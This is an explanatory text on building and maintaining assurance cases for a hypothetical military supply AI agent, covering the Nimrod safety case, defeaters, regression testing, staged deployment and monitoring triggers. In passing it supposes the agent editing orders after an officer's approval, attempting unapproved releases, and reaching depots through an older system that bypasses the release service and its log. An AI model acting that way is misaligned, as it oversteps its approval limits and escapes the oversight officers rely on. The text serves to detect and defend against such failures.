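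The claim about routes is the weakest, because none of the four pieces of evidence supports it. The proof covers only orders that pass through the release service. The runs took place in a simulated depot, which may not have included the older ordering system that can still send orders directly. The red team did not examine routes, and the trial used a stand-in depot. In GSN, this claim would have a diamond under it to show that it still needs support. To provide that support, engineers could list every service that accepts transport orders, try each one with the agent's credentials, and close any that work.

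### Four pieces of evidence, one grader

The absence of unapproved releases in the runs, the red-team exercise and the trial is less reassuring if the testers counted releases in all three with the same program, which reads the release log. Orders sent through the older system never appear in that log, so all three results could agree even if unapproved orders were leaving that way every day.

Suppose the agent is unsafe, and each of the three exercises has a 20% chance of missing the fault. If they miss it independently, the chance that all three do is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But suppose a blind spot in the shared grader accounts for 15 of those 20 percentage points. All three exercises miss the fault whenever the grader has the blind spot, so the chance that all three miss it is just over 15%. Adding more exercises with the same grader would not bring it below 15%.

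If a safe agent always passes, an official who began with even odds that the agent was safe would be 99% confident in the first situation and only about 87% confident in the second. The diagram would show three circles under one claim in both situations, so a careful team records what its pieces of evidence have in common, such as a grader, a simulator or a set of requests.

The proof doesn't use the grader, and it covers the orders edited after approval that the grader passes, so in that respect it is independent support. But like the grader, it covers only orders that go through the release service.

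The testers could connect the older system to the stand-in depot as well, then compare the orders that arrive there during the trial with the officers' own list of approvals. This would help more than another exercise because the comparison doesn't depend on the release log. An order sent through the older system would show up as a delivery that nobody had approved.

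## How an assurance case is challenged and kept up to date

Readers can see the gap in the supply agent's assurance case because the claim about routes is marked as unfinished. But a case can look complete and still be wrong. The best-known example concerns a British military aircraft.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry, which was published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

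The Nimrod already had a safety case, finished the year before. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The safety case concluded that the aircraft was safe. But Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230, listed as H73, was both open and unclassified, and the ministry's team later rated it "tolerable".

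Several people could have objected to the Nimrod safety case. BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings that the work was finished, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards were still open. The ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed them off without reading any. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped to write the case, and few people there knew it existed. In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2013) described a culture that rewarded conformity over asking awkward questions.

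Most of those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft and its use had changed. Engineers had added another hot-air system in about 1979 and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989, and the RAF had flown the fleet much harder since the late 1990s. The assumption was also contradicted by evidence from November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod while work on the safety case was still under way.

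Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. He wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but shorten them, rename them "risk cases", and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. That December, he noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations.

### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson of MIT, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) draws three criticisms from her work. The first is confirmation bias, since people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports the argument and overlook evidence that doesn't. The second is that engineers often write the case after the design is finished, when it can no longer affect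 the design. The third is that writing the case becomes a paperwork exercise.

On a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids confirmation bias because the developer doesn't choose what to show the regulator. That is an advantage, but Britain turned to safety cases after a 1970s committee found that detailed safety rules encouraged compliance without thought and were often out of date by the time they took effect, as Graydon and Holloway (2016) recount in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. A fixed list of tests for AI agents would probably go out of date even faster.

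Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) rejected some of the critics' objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. They accepted that confirmation bias was a credible risk, and pointed out that there is little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer.

### Looking for defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), aims to counter confirmation bias by making a systematic search for defeaters part of the method. Defeaters are specific reasons to doubt part of a case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains the usual classification. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust a piece of evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the claim might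 not follow even if the evidence is sound.

The supply agent's case claims that no transport order leaves without an officer's approval. It has at least one defeater of each kind.

| Defeater | Kind | What the team does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The older ordering system can still send orders directly to a depot | Rebutting | Tries the agent's credentials on every service that accepts orders, closes the ones that work, and tries again | Refuted, after a change to the system |
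| The grader passes orders that the agent edited after approval | Undermining | Corrects the grader and regrades the saved records of all 2,000 runs | Refuted if the regraded runs are clean |
| The proof covers the design of the release service, but the running software may differ | Undercutting | Tests the software with a stand-in for the model after every update | Reduced; a named official accepts the remaining doubt |

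*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under Assurance 2.0, a case is incomplete until the team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Until then, the top claim has no support, however much evidence the team has collected. The team should record how it resolved each defeater, because a later change may bring the doubt back. For instance, an engineer who reconnects the older ordering system two years from now needs to know why someone closed it.

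This rule would have stopped BAE Systems from presenting the Nimrod case as finished with 40% of its hazards still open. The rule might not have saved the aircraft, since the ministry's team could have accepted the fire hazard as a residual doubt, much as it rated the hazard "tolerable". A team can also fill its record with trivial defeaters and miss the important one. The method works only if someone with knowledge and authority questions the decisions.

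Hawkins proposes that the people writing an assurance case look for challenges every time they add a layer to the argument, instead of leaving this to a reviewer at the end. His example is an insulin pump whose list of hazards contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Some patients were allergic to the materials in earlier pumps, so the writers add allergic reactions to the list while the design can still change. They can answer a challenge by rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, showing why the evidence deserves confidence, setting conditions on how people use the system, or monitoring for the problem in service. Independent reviewers still examine the result.

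### Putting a number on confidence

An official reading a case with dozens of claims might want a single figure for how much confidence to place in it. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one. Analysts typically score each piece of evidence, then use a formula to combine the scores into a degree of confidence in the top claim.

Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 of these methods and found that nine gave implausible results in some examples. The other three had no worked example suitable for a fair test.

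One method scores the support for a claim from 0 to 1. In an example with 21 hazards, the claim that the system was safe scored 0.80. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless, and the score fell only to 0.77 because the other evidence offset it. When they next counted 19 of the hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence about it, the score dropped to 0.08.

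Another method gave 86% confidence that the system was safe, even with an input of only 0.1% confidence that the list of hazards was complete.

The evidence for the proposals was thin. Most relied on a worked example with a plausible answer. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students, and another had surveyed 21 safety experts, about 60% of whom agreed that its method would lead to more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway concluded that, without much better evidence, nobody should use the figures these methods produce to decide whether to field a critical system. The 2016 review doesn't cover newer methods, but its extreme cases are a quick way to test them.

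Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence in an assurance case can't be reduced to one measurement, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). Reviewers can instead examine the argument step by step and find the cause of every bad result before deciding whether to accept it. They then judge each remaining doubt by what would happen if it turned out to be justified.

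An assurance case can still usefully include numbers, such as the bound on unapproved releases or a result from conservative Bayesian inference. But an official cannot use either to judge how much to trust the claim that the agent has no other route to a depot.

### Software that checks or attacks a case

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* describes checking a case's logic with a reasoning program. Such a program could detect contradictions between claims, but it couldn't detect that the older ordering system still works, because that fact isn't in the case.

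A language model might suggest such a possibility, since its training data covers many other systems. The 2024 study tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could write defeaters, but that model is several generations old, so its performance is a poor guide to current tools.

An organisation can test a current tool on cases with known faults. The published case for SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system, would be a good choice because it has mismatched limits on repeated misses and a hidden weakness with the road worker. If a tool finds neither fault, nobody should be reassured when it finds nothing wrong with the supply agent's case. Testers should also count the tool's false objections, because an engineer who has to read 200 of them may miss a valid one. If the same model drafts the case and challenges it, it may overlook the same things both times.

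### When the system changes

An assurance case covers one version of a system in one setting, even if it survives every challenge. Any change to the system or setting is a potential defeater, because the evidence may no longer apply.

| Change | Evidence it undermines | Evidence that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Test runs, red-team results, and the trial's figures for the agent's errors | The proof about the release service |
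| Reworded instructions | The same results, plus saved model outputs used in tests | The proof about the release service |
| New or altered tool | Runs that used the old tool, and the claim that the agent has no other route to a depot | The proof, but only for orders that go through the release service |
| New or busier users | The rate at which officers catch errors, and possibly the mix of requests | Results for each kind of request, if people still phrase them the same way |
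| A more capable adversary | Red-team results | Runs on ordinary requests |

The last two can happen without anyone changing the software. A model rented over the internet may also change without the organisation's knowledge unless the contract requires notice. Units that receive new models within 30 days of release, as the Pentagon's strategy intends, will have to renew much of their evidence every time.

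### The cost of noticing a decline

After a change, testers usually rerun a set of tests to see whether the agent has got worse. Programmers call this regression testing. For an agent whose results vary, the testers have to compare two success rates, p₁ for the old version and p₂ for the new one. The number of independent runs they need on each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

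The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real decline of this size 80% of the time.

| Fall in success rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 93% to 71% | 45 |
| 95% to 90% | 430 |
| 99% to 98% | 2,300 |
| 99.9% to 99.8% | 23,500 |

If an agent's success rate fell from 95% to 90%, it would fail twice as often, but a test with 430 runs of each version would still miss the drop one time in five. If the testers already know the old version's success rate precisely, they can detect the drop equally often with only about 185 runs of the new version.

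Small declines can also accumulate. If ten updates each lower the success rate by half a percentage point, the agent falls from 95% to 90%, but testers who compare each version only with the previous one would rarely detect a drop. They should therefore compare every new version with the one that officials originally approved.

### Cheaper regression tests

These runs can be expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) estimates that complex tasks on the best models cost $5 to $15 per run. At that price, 100 runs on each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check.

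AgentAssay reduces the number of runs with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is clear. Suppose the testers want to know whether the supply agent's success rate is still 95% or has fallen to 90%, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the decline. They keep a running score that starts at zero:

1. Each success adds ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.054.
2. Each failure adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69.
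3. If the score falls to −1.56, they stop and conclude that the agent hasn't declined.
4. If it rises to 2.77, they stop and conclude that it has.

Twenty-nine successes in a row would end the test. On average, the test would take roughly 80 to 100 runs, compared with about 150 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. If testers run out of money before the score reaches either limit, they should report the result as inconclusive, which AgentAssay treats as a third verdict alongside pass and fail.

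Bhardwaj measured larger savings, using four models on tasks in online shopping, customer support and programming.

| Method | New runs per check | Cost per check | Changes in behaviour detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Sequential test with behavioural fingerprints | 20 | $0.059 | 86% |
| Full system, using saved recordings | 0 | $0 | 94% |

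The 78% saving from the sequential test is close to a best case, because every run passed and the test therefore always stopped after 22 runs. An agent whose pass rate had fallen to 90% would still get through 22 runs without a failure about 10% of the time, which is the error rate that Bhardwaj allowed, and one whose pass rate had fallen to 95% would do so 32% of the time. The tasks were also short. The models produced between about 100 and 560 tokens per run on average, far fewer than an agent that takes 40 steps would.

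A behavioural fingerprint is a list of numbers that summarises a run, such as which tools the agent used and how many steps it took. Comparing fingerprints can reveal a change in behaviour before the pass rate changes. But every run in the experiment passed, so it didn't show that the method can detect an agent getting worse. The paper also reports the detection figure inconsistently, as 86% in the table but 79% or 80% in some other places. Bhardwaj is preparing experiments that deliberately make agents perform worse. For now, a changed fingerprint is a good reason to run more tests, but an unchanged one doesn't justify skipping them.

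The "100%" saving comes from analysing old recordings, which lets testers apply a new rule without running the agent again. The supply agent's testers do this when they regrade their 2,000 runs for orders edited after approval. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, this method can't show whether a new version performs worse, because no recordings of that version exist yet.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

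Discarding all earlier evidence after every update would be wasteful, especially when the update is a small fix. But the team can keep old evidence only if it states an assumption that relates the new version to the old one. Salako and Muhammad describe research on self-driving cars that assumes a change was an improvement, and so uses safe driving before the change to support claims about safety afterwards.

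Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old version of the supply agent met its target and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The chance that at least one of these judgements is wrong is at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the target. New tests can raise that figure, and the team will need fewer of them than if it had started from nothing.

Most of the work is in justifying the 90%. If the only change is a corrected depot address, engineers can confirm that by comparing the two versions of the software. If the supplier has replaced the model, a higher benchmark score doesn't show that the new model follows the approval rule at least as well as the old one. AgentAssay can also start a sequential test from the old version's results. However, its error rates hold only if the two versions' success rates differ by no more than half the decline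 that testers are looking for, which comes close to assuming what the test is meant to find out.

Regulators can settle some of these assumptions in advance. Mirto and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The supply agent's team could agree with its approving official that rewording an instruction requires 430 new runs, and that a new model requires those runs and a new red-team exercise.

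### Letting exposure grow with the evidence

Staged deployment means starting with a small amount of real work and adding more as the system operates without failing. Salako and Muhammad describe a version called confidence bootstrapping, which Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving cars. After each period of safe driving, the assessor makes a cautious estimate of the chance that the next period will be free of failures, and uses it to decide how much driving to allow.

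A simpler calculation for the supply agent uses Littlewood and Strigini's rule that a system known only to have handled n requests without failing has an n/(n + m) chance of handling m more without failing. Suppose the officer wants at least a 90% chance of getting through each stage without a failure. Each stage can then contain at most one ninth as many requests as the agent has already handled without failing. After the 2,000 failure-free runs, the first stage could contain 222 real requests and, if none of those failed, the second could contain 246. After eight successful stages, the ninth could be as large as a full day's work at all the depots.

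On the same evidence, however, the agent has only a 43% chance of completing all eight stages without a failure. Staging lets the organisation stop at a failure when the agent has handled a few hundred new orders since the last review, instead of several months' worth, but it doesn't make the agent safer.

The early stages also have to resemble the later ones. A quiet depot with an enthusiastic commander is an easy place to start, but 1,000 orders without an error there may be little evidence of how the agent would perform at a busy depot during a shortage. If the supplier replaces the model at the fifth stage, the team has to justify still counting the first four as evidence.

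### Monitoring and triggers

The Australian Government requires its agencies to evaluate AI agents continuously, under an addendum to its technical standard for AI. Agencies must test agents against unexpected inputs, check that they stay within their constraints and access controls, measure how often they complete tasks, and review and re-validate them periodically. They must also check whether an agent picks the right tool and gives it accurate parameters, and how well the agent updates and retrieves information in its memory.

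The list fits the parts of an agent well, and the requirement about memory is especially useful because memory can change an agent's behaviour without any software update. But the requirement for periodic re-validation sets no interval or pass mark. An agency that re-validates once a year could comply even if its supplier changed the model four times between validations. The supply agent's team would do better to decide in advance which events require action.

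| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or tools change | Any change | Run the regression tests before further use |
| Officers reject more drafts | 59 or more of 500 in a day, when 40 is normal | Read the rejected drafts and look for a cause |
| Officers miss planted errors | Catch rate below the figure in the case | Reduce the number of drafts per officer |
| The agent tries to release an order without approval | One attempt | Suspend it at that depot and reconstruct the run |
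| An order reaches a depot without approval | One order | Stop the agent at every depot |

The threshold of 59 would cause a false alarm less than once a year. If the true rejection rate rose from 8% to 12%, the team would probably notice within two days. The team also needs to investigate a fall in rejections, since it could mean that the agent has improved or that officers have stopped reading the drafts.

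Automatic signals cover only problems that somebody anticipated, so clerks and officers need an easy way to report others. A useful report contains the agent's version, the full trajectory, and the kind of failure. The team should treat each report as a defeater, meaning a possible reason to doubt the assurance case, and record how they resolved it. Nimrod aircraft had leaked fuel for decades before the accident, and people had come to see the leaks as normal. Requiring the team to respond to every report in the safety case makes it harder, though not impossible, for people to accept recurring problems in this way.

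If the team can't quickly find the cause of a problem, it may want to return to an earlier version of the agent. This requires a saved copy of the instructions, tool descriptions and memory, as well as access to the old model, which a supplier may have withdrawn. If the memory isn't restored too, the old version could start with mistaken notes that the new one wrote. The team should practise the switch in advance. It also needs enough clerks who can still do the work by hand, in case the earlier version has the same fault.

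### When one failure is too many

A monitor can report that a truck has left with the wrong blood for a field hospital, but the patient may die before anyone can correct the order. An agent that fails on one request in 100,000 would still have about an 84% chance of failing at least once in its first year at the depots. Staged deployment would delay the first failure, and returning to an earlier version would help only with later orders.

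Near misses can warn of some failures. Each time the release service blocks an unapproved order, the team learns about a dangerous attempt before any harm occurs. But a wrong choice of blood product may not be preceded by near misses. If the draft looks normal and the officer approves it, the team may first learn of the error from the hospital.

For failures like this, the safeguards have to work before the order is sent. A conventional program could refuse any blood product that isn't on a list approved for that hospital, and engineers could prove that it does. If the right choice depends on judgement that no program can check, the organisation could leave those orders to trained clerks. Clerks make mistakes too, so the organisation should measure their error rate and reconsider using the agent for these orders only if the agent's rate is lower.
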